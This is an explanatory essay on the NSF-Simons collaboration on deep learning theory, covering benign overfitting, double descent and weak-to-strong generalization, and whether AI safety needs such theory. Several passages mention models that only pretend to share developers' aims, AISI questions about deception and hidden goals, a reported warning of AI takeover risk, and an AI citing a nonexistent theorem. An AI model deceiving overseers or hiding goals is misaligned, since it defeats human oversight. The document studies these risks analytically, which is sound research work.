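# The NSF-Simons Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning and its relevance to AI safety

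## What is the collaboration, and what did it set out to explain?

The Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning is a group of eleven mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists at eight institutions who won a joint grant in 2020 to study why deep learning works. Peter Bartlett of the University of California, Berkeley, directs the group. Deep learning is the training of neural networks, which are functions built from layers of simple operations. A computer adjusts numbers in these functions, called parameters, step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. By 2020 engineers had used deep learning successfully to recognize images and speech, but no one had a satisfactory mathematical explanation of its success, and much of what practitioners did went against the advice in statistics textbooks.

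### Money, members and meetings

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency, and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, each provided half of the money. In its call for proposals, NSF planned for two projects of up to five years, with $20 million in total from the two funders and at most $2 million a year for each project. When it announced the winners, NSF reported $10 million over five years for each team. *Emmanuel Abbé part of team that wins deep-learning research award*, a notice from one member's Swiss university, EPFL, instead describes a single $10 million split between the two teams. That doesn't match the budget in the call, and Penn Engineering's *Penn researchers join NSF Simons Foundation collaboration* gives the full $10 million for the other team alone.

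The grant's scheduled term is over. Grantome, which republishes federal award records, lists a budget period from September 1, 2020 to August 31, 2025, and the Simons Foundation's page *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* is labeled "Closed". The grant could still have been extended, since Grantome's copy may miss a later change and "Closed" may mean only that the program no longer takes applications.

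Bin Yu, also at Berkeley, was Bartlett's co-investigator. The other principal investigators were Emmanuel Abbé (EPFL), Mikhail Belkin (University of California, San Diego), Amit Daniely (Hebrew University), Andrea Montanari (Stanford), Alexander Rakhlin (MIT), Nathan Srebro (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago) and Roman Vershynin (University of California, Irvine). Elchanan Mossel and Nike Sun, both at MIT, were also co-investigators. Belkin later argued that managing the risks of AI requires the kind of theory the group was seeking.

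Much of the money went to supporting people and bringing them together. The plan included a centrally organized postdoc program, visits between institutions, an annual summer school and workshops open to the public. According to the Berkeley press release in BigDATAwire's *UC Berkeley to Lead $10M NSF/Simons Foundation Project* (2020), the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, a research center at Berkeley, would host most of the activities, and two people from industry, one at Google and one at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, would advise the project. NSF required the senior members of both teams to attend annual meetings in New York.

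Talks at the Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning's *MoDL Collaboration Meeting 2024* (2024) in San Diego covered typical topics for the group, including how neural networks learn parities, why the training loss sometimes spikes, and how large step sizes affect gradient descent. The topics were somewhat closer to language models a year later at the Simons Foundation's *2025 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* (2025), where both teams reported on their fifth year. Speakers there discussed watermarks for machine-written text, ways to measure which combinations of inputs drive a model's output, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model outperforms the weaker model that supplied its training labels.

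### The puzzle and the three hypotheses

Suppose a researcher has n examples, each a pair of an input x (an image, say) and a correct output y (its label). Training picks a function f from the many that a network can compute. A loss ℓ measures how wrong f is on one example. The training error is the average loss over the n examples, and the test error is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same probability distribution:

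training error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

test error = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Generalization is how well a trained model performs on data it was not trained on. The theory usually measures it by the test error, on the assumption that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. If a hospital trains a model on scans from one machine and then uses it on scans from another, there is a distribution shift, meaning that the data the model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. A low test error on scans from the first machine then doesn't guarantee that the model will perform well on scans from the second.

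Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training error and test error. It restricts the model to a family of functions simple enough that the two errors are close for every function in the family at once, a property called uniform convergence. A good fit to the training data is then evidence of good predictions. The argument fails for interpolation, which means fitting the training data exactly, including its noise (the part of y that the input cannot predict, such as measurement errors or mislabeled images). With squared loss and noise of variance σ², no predictor can have a test error below σ², but an interpolating model has a training error of zero. The gap is at least σ² however many examples there are, so a proof cannot work by showing that the gap is small.

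Large networks often predict well even when they fit noisy labels perfectly, contrary to the usual textbook warning. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote one textbook as saying that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

The collaboration built its research on three hypotheses about how this can happen. One is that overparameterization makes optimization efficient. A network is overparameterized when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly. A training method that only makes small changes that reduce the error could get stuck at a setting where the error is still high but no small change lowers it. The conjecture is that extra parameters prevent this, because each training example imposes a constraint, and when there are many more parameters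 than constraints, such a simple method can find a near-perfect fit.

Another hypothesis is that interpolation with implicit regularization allows generalization. Ordinary regularization adds a penalty for complexity to the training objective. Implicit regularization is the tendency of a training method to reach a particular kind of solution even though no term in the objective favors it. For example, when gradient descent trains a linear model from weights of zero, each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay in the space those inputs span. Only one perfect fit lies in that space, and it is the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights).

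The remaining hypothesis is that depth, the stacking of layers, gives rich representations by composition, because each layer builds on the previous layer's output. For example, a network might combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects.

In *Deep learning*, a survey that the grant helped to fund, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) assessed the first two hypotheses. They found proofs of both in special cases, nearly all of which involved models that are linear in a fixed set of features or networks that behave almost like such models during training. None of the results they reviewed supported the idea that more layers help optimization or generalization, though they thought depth was probably crucial for what a network can express compactly.

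### Benign overfitting

The clearest result behind the second hypothesis is slightly older than the grant. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) studied linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. They called this perhaps the simplest setting in which the puzzle might appear. With more coordinates than examples, many choices of weights can fit the data perfectly, and they analyzed the choice with the smallest norm. They worked out when its overfitting is benign, meaning that it fits noisy data exactly with little harm to its predictions on new data.

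The answer depends on how the variance of the inputs spreads over different directions. Rotate the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and order them by variance, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on. The excess error, meaning test error beyond that of the best linear rule, then has one part that comes from the signal and another that comes from the noise. Up to constant factors, the noise part is

σ² × (k*/n + n/R)

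Here σ² is the noise variance and n is the sample size. k* is the number of high-variance directions, defined as the smallest k for which the variances of the remaining directions add up to at least b × n times the largest of them, where b is a constant. R is the effective dimension of the remaining directions, defined as the square of the sum of their variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. When those variances are all equal, R is the number of remaining directions, and when a few dominate, it is much smaller. The theorem gives a lower bound of the same form as the upper bound, so it also identifies cases in which overfitting is harmful. For instance, if k* is not small compared with n, the expected excess error is at least a constant fraction of the noise variance.

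The first fraction, k*/n, reflects the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n noisy examples. The second comes from the leftover directions. If there are R of them with equal variance λ, and R is much larger than n, the smallest-norm fit spreads the noise over all of them, which adds about nσ²/(Rλ) to the squared norm of the weights. A new input has variance λ in each of these directions, so the resulting error is λ times that amount, or σ²n/R, which shrinks as R grows.

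Now some numbers. Let n = 1,000, and let the inputs have ten directions of variance 1 and a million directions of variance 0.00001. Then k* = 10 and R = 1,000,000, and the bracket comes to 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. Constants aside, fitting every noisy label exactly costs about one percent of the noise variance. Replace the million directions with 10,000 of variance 0.001, which leaves the total variance unchanged. R falls to 10,000 and the bracket rises to 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, ten times as much. (This second case takes b to be no more than ten. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so the comparison means more than either figure alone.)

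By contrast, the bound on the signal part is small only when the total variance, divided by the largest single variance, is small compared with n. In both examples that ratio is 20 and n is 1,000. There must therefore be very many low-variance directions, but their variances must add up to little. These two requirements are hard to meet together in an infinite-dimensional space with a fixed distribution. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the variances fall off like 1/(k^α × ln^β(k+1)), overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β exceeds 1. Spaces of large but finite dimension allow a much wider range of variance patterns.

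The bound applies only to new data from the training distribution. The fitted noise is harmless there because new inputs hardly vary in the directions where it sits. Suppose that, in use, the variance of the inputs in those million directions rises from 0.00001 to 0.001. The second fraction then rises from 0.001 to 0.1, although the model has not changed. Tests on data from the original distribution would not reveal the problem.

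Even without a shift, the result needs strong assumptions. One is that the model is well specified, meaning that the average of y given x is a linear function of x. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that when this fails, the smallest-norm fit generally does not approach the best linear predictor as data accumulate, so benign overfitting should not be the normal expectation in linear regression with squared loss. Bartlett, Long and their co-authors pointed out that their theorem does not directly apply to deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost linearly, because the features of such networks violate its independence assumptions.

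In the later survey, Bartlett and colleagues extend an idea from regression, conjecturing that a trained deep network is also the sum of two functions: a simple one that does the predicting and a spiky one that passes through the noisy training points but is negligible almost everywhere else. They can write down both functions for linear models, but they called it a wide-open problem whether nonlinear networks split this way. They also report an exact result for a random feature model, a two-layer network in which the first layer is random and fixed and only the last layer is trained. Above a certain signal-to-noise ratio, adding any explicit penalty on the weights increases this model's test error, so (near) interpolation is the best policy for it.

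### Double descent

Belkin had found a related pattern before joining the collaboration. He and his colleagues trained models of increasing size on the same data and plotted test error against the number of parameters. The error first falls and then rises, as expected from textbooks. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can first fit the training data exactly. Beyond that it falls a second time, typically below its earlier minimum, so the pattern is called double descent. In one experiment they trained random feature models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. With 10,000 features the classifier had no predictive ability, but with many more it outperformed every smaller model.

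They again explain this by the norm of the weights. At the threshold, few perfect fits are available, and they tend to swing wildly between data points. A larger model has many perfect fits, including smoother ones with smaller weights. When they fitted ten points with 40 random features, the scaled norm of the weights was about 695. With 4,000 features, it was about 159. In the regression result, the error also peaks at the threshold. When there are exactly as many equal-variance directions as examples, the noise adds at least a constant fraction of its own variance to the error.

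Double descent probably matters little for current practice. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back to about three decades before its rediscovery and shows it in an ordinary linear model, so it is not specific to deep networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because early stopping (ending training before the fit is perfect) removes the peak. Belkin and his co-authors had already noted that ImageNet, a set of about a million images in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters to fit perfectly, more than many networks of the time had. Double descent refutes the textbook rule that a perfect fit predicts badly, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a company enlarges a language model.

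### The stated aims, and those of the sister project

The collaboration promised to explain why deep learning succeeds in practice, use that understanding to clarify the limits of current methods, extend those methods to new domains, and open the mathematical problems that arise to study. Its description does not mention AI safety.

The other team that NSF and Simons funded had aims that sound closer to AI safety. THEORINET (Transferable, Hierarchical, Expressive, Optimal, Robust, Interpretable NETworks) began under René Vidal at Johns Hopkins University. According to its abstract, as reproduced by Grantome, people use deep networks as black boxes without formal guarantees, and the networks' confidence scores for their answers are often inaccurate. The team wanted to design networks with guaranteed robustness and interpretability, among other properties. One of its co-investigators was Jacob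 Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who also works on AI safety. Still, THEORINET's description doesn't use the term either. Robustness there is a mathematical property of a predictor, such as stability under small changes to its input, which is much narrower than whether an AI system will act as people intend.

The teams differ partly in emphasis, since both answered the same call, in which NSF asked for work on the "interpretability, reliability, stability, validation, and fairness of algorithms". In its press release, the Berkeley team mentioned deep learning's sensitivity to manipulated data as a limitation that theory might help address. Yu, who had used deep learning in neuroscience, went further and warned that it could cause harm if people misused it, especially in health and medicine.

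## Why do some researchers think AI safety needs a theory of deep learning?

In 2023 Mikhail Belkin, one of the collaboration's principal investigators, published an article called "The necessity of machine learning theory in mitigating AI risk". In the extracts in Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023), he calls a mathematical theory of deep learning "a prerequisite for managing risk" as society comes to depend on AI. He didn't mainly mean theorems. By theory he meant "identifying precise measurable quantities and mathematically describing their patterns", as physicists and engineers do. Laid out in steps, his argument runs roughly like this:

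1. Society is adopting deep learning systems widely, so people need to be able to control them, and to counter them in the hands of an adversary.
2. People cannot do this without understanding the principles on which the systems work.
3. Understanding of this sort means a mathematical theory that relates measurable quantities to one another.
4. Managing the risk therefore requires a mathematical theory of deep learning.

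Belkin also thinks such a theory is within reach. He attributes the success of deep learning to general patterns in data, which he compares to gravity, rather than to coincidences in particular cases.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Belkin supports it by writing that it is "difficult to see how" anyone could control such complex systems otherwise, which is a reason to doubt the alternatives but doesn't rule them out. His wording is weaker in *How do neural networks learn?*, a UC San Diego article about his research. There he says that without knowing how networks learn, it is "very hard to establish" whether their responses are reliable.

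The claim that AI would be very hard to make safe without a theory of deep learning is weaker than the claim that it would be impossible. If theory is only useful, it competes with testing, monitoring and regulation for money and people, but nothing can replace it if it is necessary. Either way, safety might require a different kind of theory from the one this collaboration produced.

### Steam engines and aspirin

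In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland (2025) used the history of steam engines to argue that AI safety needs a theory of deep learning. In the early 1800s, engineers made steam engines more fuel-efficient by tinkering. In 1817, a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A select committee of the House of Commons recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. By Hoogland's count, scientists took another two to five decades to develop the theory, including thermodynamics, that explained how the engines behaved.

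Hoogland thinks AI is at about the stage steam power had reached in 1817. Developers' guardrails are like safety valves, and their tests for dangerous capabilities are like pressure tests. Developers also have scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as they add data, parameters and computing power. These formulas predict that error much better than they predict how well the model will do at any particular task.

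At face value, the story counts against the claim that theory is necessary, because the safety rules came before the thermodynamics. Aspirin is a similar case. Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology, points out that scientists discovered it in the late 19th century but couldn't explain how it worked until the late 20th. Zittrain warns that people who rely on unexplained answers accumulate "intellectual debt", which he thinks is growing quickly in machine learning. Still, patients benefited from aspirin for most of a century before scientists could explain it.

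Trial and error worked in these cases largely because the next case resembled the last. A pressure test on one boiler is good evidence about another of the same design at the same pressure, but poor evidence about a boiler at three times the pressure. Hoogland thinks theory is needed for situations of the second kind. Boiler-makers could also write rules after an explosion, but there might be no chance to do so after the first serious failure of a very capable AI system if it did far more damage. The argument that theory is necessary is therefore much stronger for future systems that greatly exceed today's than for those already in use.

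Hoogland also argues that two models can behave identically on all the training data but differently in use, for example because one of them only pretends to share its developers' aims. Tests that resemble the training data won't distinguish them. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) observes that most alignment techniques work by changing the data a model trains on. If so, developers need to know how data shapes a model's internal structure, and how that structure shapes its behavior on new inputs.

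### What a theory could do

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose a physics-like account of training that they call learning mechanics. Their safety argument is more modest than Belkin's. They think AI will probably need some regulation, and that rules are hard to write while nobody can describe the technology clearly. A theory could help with oversight and control by identifying the important variables and mechanisms in large models. Governments regulate medicines by their trial results without always knowing how they work, so regulation may not require a theory, though one would be useful. The argument is strongest when a regulator wants to limit a property that nobody can yet measure.

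The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has turned this general hope into research questions. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the agenda for its Alignment Project, begins from the fact that infinitely many functions can match the same training data and differ everywhere else. A model's inductive bias is whatever makes it learn one of these functions rather than another, and it depends on the optimizer, the architecture, the order of the data and so on. Implicit regularization is the part that comes from the training method, and for linear regression mathematicians know exactly which solution results: the perfect fit with the smallest norm. AISI wants answers of this kind about properties that matter for safety:

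- Which choices of optimizer or architecture do most to tilt a model toward helpful rather than deceptive behavior?
- When does a network that appears aligned on its training data stop behaving that way in new situations?
- How quickly do models forget safety constraints during further fine-tuning, and can anyone derive an upper limit on the rate?

A company that adapts someone else's model could immediately use an answer to the question about forgetting to work out how much fine-tuning it can do before it has to repeat the safety tests. The question about deception is harder even to state, because deception, unlike a norm, has no formula. AISI also asks whether researchers can define a statistic that tracks hidden goals in a model, and knows of no earlier work on this. Such a statistic would be a good example of Belkin's "precise measurable quantities".

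### What if use doesn't resemble training?

Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, notes in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025) that existing learning theory gives guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the training data poorly covered most of the situations that arise in use, the system's errors can be arbitrarily large. Many of the failures that worry safety researchers are of this sort, including attacks with unusual prompts and models that behave well only in settings that resemble training.

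Dietterich's remedy comes from safety engineering. Engineers first define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which they expect a system to work, and divide it into scenarios. Dietterich would have developers collect data to cover every scenario and then check the model's behavior between examples. For a model f and two neighboring training inputs x₁ and x₂, they would find the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

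|f(αx₁ + (1−α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1−α)f(x₂)]|

A small value means that the model stays close to a straight line between the two examples and does nothing strange there.

The smallest-norm fit in linear regression, the collaboration's own example, passes this check perfectly because the expression is always zero for a linear function. Yet in the worked example of benign overfitting, extra variance in a million quiet directions raised one part of the error a hundredfold. The check covers only the region between training examples, and the inputs that caused the increase lay outside it. Only good coverage of the domain protects against such inputs. Dietterich observes that general-purpose AI has no defined domain outside narrow applications.

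The usual reply is that this fault in current theory is a reason to develop better theory. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says the traditional assumption of a single, unchanging data distribution has led to "elegant theory" that breaks down in real applications. It recommends developing new algorithms, and theory to accompany them, that are robust to changes in the distribution and also adapt in real time. It also warns that a single model built to withstand every change may be so cautious that it performs badly.

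Even a theorem about one distribution can help locate the danger. The regression result shows that harm would come from changes in the quiet directions, so an engineer could monitor them. This argument supports theory in general, but the best-known guarantees still don't cover the cases that matter most for safety.

### What if theory comes too late?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. Theory rarely develops that quickly. Simon and colleagues hope the open problems they list will be solved within a decade, and they expect that building up to a theory of large language models will "take considerable time". *On developing a mathematical theory of interpretability* says that careful mathematics is slow enough for engineering practice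 to change while the proofs are still under way, but that truly reliable interpretability may require such mathematics.

In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes a group that worked mostly on finding a mathematical foundation for alignment, then turned to outreach and policy because its members thought too little time remained. Kosoy, who also works on alignment theory, expects somewhat longer timelines and did not make the same change.

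Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories are useful well before a complete one exists. Their examples are scaling laws, rules for transferring training settings from small models to large ones, better optimizers, and methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. Tracing outputs has a fairly clear use in safety work. The others mainly help companies train stronger models, so they are weak evidence that theory will make AI safer in the next three years.

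The timing objection doesn't refute Belkin's premise that safety requires a theory, though. If the premise is true and the theory won't arrive in three years, developers should slow down rather than proceed without it. Christiano's warning does undermine any plan that relies on theory alone while companies continue at their present speed.

### What if AI works out the theory first?

AI might also shorten the wait. A good example from optimization theory came in June 2026, on a problem that two of the collaboration's principal investigators had worked on. In 1937 Stefan Kaczmarz proposed a simple way to solve a system of linear equations, which is to repeatedly pick one equation and move to the nearest point that satisfies it. When the equations are picked at random, this is the oldest known case of stochastic gradient descent, the family of methods that developers use to train language models.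 Each step of these methods uses only a small sample of the data. Roman Vershynin and a co-author proved in 2009 that picking at random makes Kaczmarz's method converge reliably. In 2014 Nathan Srebro and two co-authors observed that the average of all the points visited comes within an error of ε after about 1/ε steps.

In practice people use the last point rather than the average, but nobody had proved the same rate for the last point. The best earlier proof gave an upper bound of about 1/ε^(4/3) steps. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps instead of 1,000.

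In *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, Dereziński and Dong (2026) describe how they closed the gap. They first gave the problem to ChatGPT and Gemini separately. ChatGPT's answer was that the question was open, while Gemini's was that the faster rate holds, supported by an argument that had holes and cited a theorem that does not exist. But Gemini's answer also drew a connection to functional analysis that the two researchers hadn't known about. They wrote this connection up as a hint and gave it to ChatGPT, which produced an elementary proof that they then checked themselves.

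More automated systems have had mixed results in learning theory. In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a team of AI agents on nine problems taken from that year's Conference on Learning Theory open questions. Two runs produced candidate theorems that addressed the problem as posed. The other seven ended in special cases, restricted methods or results that needed extra assumptions.

Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory, and they expect human experts to remain involved. The Kaczmarz proof is consistent with this prediction, but the field is moving fast, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis only a few months after they made the prediction. Their stronger reply is that people will need to oversee AI systems unless they are willing to let the systems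 police themselves, and that a theory people can follow gives them "a foot in the door".

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede raise a similar question about mathematics, arguing that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs of 2026 do not. A mathematician who mainly wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can ignore this objection, because a computer has checked every step. An overseer can't ignore it, because the check establishes only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and somebody still has to judge whether those assumptions describe the network that a company is about to release. If only another AI system, or the same one, can judge that, people still have to trust an AI system.

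### What if theory speeds up AI?

In November 2026 Michael Nielsen took down *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a well-known online textbook he wrote between 2011 and 2015. On the page that replaced it, he explains that he does not want to help train people for work he thinks endangers humanity (Nielsen, 2026). He applies much the same reasoning to technical alignment research, which he thinks speeds up AI development by making systems more acceptable to customers and governments.

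Deep learning theory faces the same criticism. Simon and colleagues list faster training and better performance from the same data and computing power among its practical benefits. Hoogland says that "alignment techniques are capability techniques". For instance, developers use reinforcement learning with an automatic checker of mathematical answers to make a model better at reasoning, and they use much the same method with human preferences as the signal to make it more helpful and less harmful. A theory of how training shapes models would improve both kinds of training.

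One objection is that companies have managed without theory so far. Simon and colleagues admit that it plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, where most methods came from trial and error. But companies can't safely use trial and error to find out how a catastrophe happens, as they can to raise a benchmark score, so theory may have more to add on safety than on performance. Which of the two a result helps depends heavily on the question it answers. A limit on how fast models forget safety constraints would do little to make them more capable, for example, while a better rule for setting the learning rate would mostly improve performance.

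That reply doesn't address Nielsen's deeper worry. He thinks very capable AI, no matter who controlled it, would uncover destructive technologies faster than society could build defenses against them. If he is right, a complete theory of deep learning would not be enough for safety, even if it were necessary.

### Is this the kind of theory that safety requires?

Belkin's definition of theory fits some of the collaboration's work much better than the rest. Double descent fits well because it began as a pattern that he and his colleagues measured in real models, while the benign overfitting result is a theorem about an idealized model. Simon and colleagues take a similar view to Belkin's. They think the statistical approach of Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin raises important questions, but that the answers will come from close study of how training unfolds. They also prefer accurate predictions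 of average behavior to rigorous bounds on the worst case.

That preference is a drawback for safety. AISI points out that arguments about average behavior give little assurance when an attacker can push a model into rare but unsafe states. It describes oversight methods for which researchers have proved that a property such as honesty holds in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is one in 10,000 and the system gives a million answers, about a hundred of them may be dishonest, and an attacker will look for the prompts that produce them. Belkin wanted theory partly to help people counter AI in adversarial situations, and a theory of average behavior might not do that. Worst-case bounds are more familiar to learning theorists, though they usually prove them for data whose distribution doesn't change.

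Others think safety needs a theory of cognition instead. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* says that AI researchers once tried to develop one, and complains that most have given up trying to understand minds. On this view, a researcher could explain why large networks predict well without knowing much about what a particular network is trying to achieve. Simon and colleagues partly agree. They assign the study of a model's goals and personality to a "psychology" of deep learning, which they describe as the level of study farthest from their own.

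## Do results on simplified models tell us anything about frontier systems?

Most theorems in deep learning theory concern models far simpler than frontier systems. They cover linear regression, kernel methods (which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs) and two-layer networks, and they usually assume that the data come from one convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. A frontier system is typically a transformer, the deep architecture behind today's language models. Developers pretrain it to predict enormous amounts of text, then train it further by reinforcement learning, which has the model make attempts and strengthens whatever scores well. They then run it as an agent, which uses tools, reads the results and chooses its next step. Because an agent's actions partly determine what it sees next, its inputs don't come from a fixed distribution.

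### The case against simplified models

Simplified models differ from frontier systems in more important ways than size. Many proofs work only because the network's internal features hardly change during training, as happens in very wide networks with a common way of scaling the initial weights. The network then behaves as if it were linear in its parameters, so mathematicians can calculate where training will end. But such a network cannot adapt its internal representation to the data, as Simon and colleagues point out, so theories of it often overestimate how many examples a real network needs. A critic can argue that these proofs leave out much of what makes deep learning work, and that adding parameters to the model in the proof won't fix this.

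Critics also complain that theory has contributed little to practice, and Andrea Montanari, one of the collaboration's principal investigators, broadly agrees. In the slides for a 2025 lecture, *The Mathematics of Large Machine Learning Models*, Montanari asks whether recent progress was a success of the scientific method and answers "Not really!" Researchers instead set a benchmark, compete on it and spread the winning architecture. By the time a theorist tries to explain why that architecture is winning, another may have replaced it. Montanari suggests asking "very fundamental questions about very general phenomena" instead, such as whether more data or a more complex model always helps, and by how much.

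Montanari's answer suggests that the critique can be tested by taking a general question that matters for safety, looking at what theorists have proved about it in a simplified model, and checking how much of the result holds in larger models.

### People supervising stronger machines

A good candidate is whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. Developers now align language models largely by rewarding answers that people rate highly. That works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and nobody can properly check a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study this problem before such models existed. Working at OpenAI, they let a small language model stand in for the human supervisor:

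1. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model (that is, trained it further) on those labels alone.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

They then calculated the share of the gap that the student recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

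If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 recovered about half on standard language tasks when it was trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. Adding a term to the loss that encouraged confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80 percent. Results were poor on reward modeling, in which a model learns to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. This is a bad sign because reward modeling is the task closest to how developers align their products. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students with weak supervisors still do worse than models trained on correct labels.

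Burns and colleagues suspected that the large model had already learned much of what it needed in pretraining, and that the weak labels only elicited it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student can outperform its teacher just by being bigger, a question of the same general kind as Montanari's.

Nathan Srebro, a principal investigator of the collaboration, co-wrote the paper. The acknowledgements list an OpenAI grant and unspecified NSF support for another co-author, but not the collaboration, so the theorem is best described as work by one of the collaboration's investigators.

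### How a student can beat its teacher

Both models are random feature models, so training changes only the last layer. The teacher has few features and learns from unlimited ground-truth data, so it errs only because it is small. The student has vastly more features (infinitely many in the proofs). Its last layer starts at zero and learns only from the teacher's labels, and training stops early. The loss is the mean squared error against the ground truth, scaled so that always predicting zero gives a loss of 1.

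The simplest version is linear. The truth depends on a few input directions with high variance, and many other directions have low variance and are irrelevant. The teacher has too few features to separate the two, so it puts some weight on the irrelevant directions, and most of its error lies there. The student copies the teacher at different speeds in different directions. After training for time t, it has copied a fraction

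1 − e^(−λt)

of the teacher's weight in a direction of variance λ. Take t = 5. In a direction of variance 1, the student has copied 99.3 percent of the teacher's weight, and in one of variance 0.01 only 4.9 percent. Because the loss squares errors, the mistake in the second direction now costs the student about 0.2 percent of what it costs the teacher. With unlimited training, the student would copy everything, including the mistakes, and its advantage would disappear.

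Medvedev and colleagues proved that in the linear model the student's loss can fall to about the square of the teacher's. For networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, they obtained an exponent of about 1.49, with the help of an unproved but well-tested assumption. Their simulations of the linear model closely fit the formula

student loss = 1.12 × (teacher loss)^2.03

With a teacher loss of 0.08, the formula gives a student loss of about 0.007, more than 90 percent lower, even though the student is trained without any correct labels.

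They also proved that it can't do much better. If the teacher's loss is L, the student's loss is at least

(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4

which is never less than three quarters of L². Most of the reason is simple. When the truth has a mean square of 1, the teacher's predictions have a mean square of at most 1 − L, so they are too small on average. A student that starts from zero never ends up with larger predictions than its teacher's, so it also falls short of the truth, however good its features are. This argument alone gives a limit of (1 − √(1 − L))², which applies even to a chain of students in which each learns from the one before.

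| Teacher's loss | Lowest possible loss for one student | Limit for any chain of students |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The last row matters most for safety. A teacher with a loss of 0.9 is barely informative, and no larger student can learn to predict well from its labels. If people's judgments of some very advanced work were only slightly better than guesses, a bigger model trained on them in this way would not judge that work well either.

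However, the limit covers a student with pretrained features only if its last layer starts from zero, not if the student starts from its pretrained weights. A student that starts from those weights may already be better at the task than its teacher. Burns and colleagues mostly fine-tuned their students from pretrained weights, so the limit doesn't apply to most of the experiments that inspired it.

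### Closer to real training

Later work has removed several of the simplifications. The teacher in the theorem has learned as well as its size allows, but *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives the teacher a limited number of noisy examples. Both the teacher and the student use ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. The student can use its own penalty to correct for a teacher's penalty that is too small, but if the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value, a student with the same kind of penalty never outperforms the teacher. To do better, the student needs another advantage, such as a penalty better suited to the task.

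In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), Oh, Song and Yun let the student learn features by training the first layer of a two-layer network for images. Each image contains easy clues, hard clues or both, and the teacher can use only the easy ones. The teacher usually labels images with both kinds correctly, so the student can learn the hard clues from those labels and then recognize images with only hard clues, where the teacher guesses. The student's overfitting to the teacher's labels is benign with a moderate amount of data but harmful with too little. With plenty of data, the student does best early in training, and in experiments it fell back nearly to the teacher's level when training continued.

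Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, come closest to the original experiment. Their student has pretrained features and learns a reward model over many training steps. Pretraining has identified the s-dimensional part of a d-dimensional input space that matters for the task, but not the relevant direction within it. They prove that the student finds this direction in about s^1.5 steps, ignoring logarithms and constants. If s is 100 and d is 10,000, that means 1,000 steps, fewer than the roughly 10,000 examples that any method would need without the pretraining. The student also retains what it had learned about other tasks. However, the proof requires a teacher that is already close to correct on its own task, and both networks still have two layers.

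Srebro suggested the topic of a further follow-up, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026). It raises the exponent for ReLU networks from 1.49 to 2 for certain simple targets, under a similar unproved assumption. The improvement can be smaller when a target mixes simple and complicated parts, because each part has its own best time to stop training.

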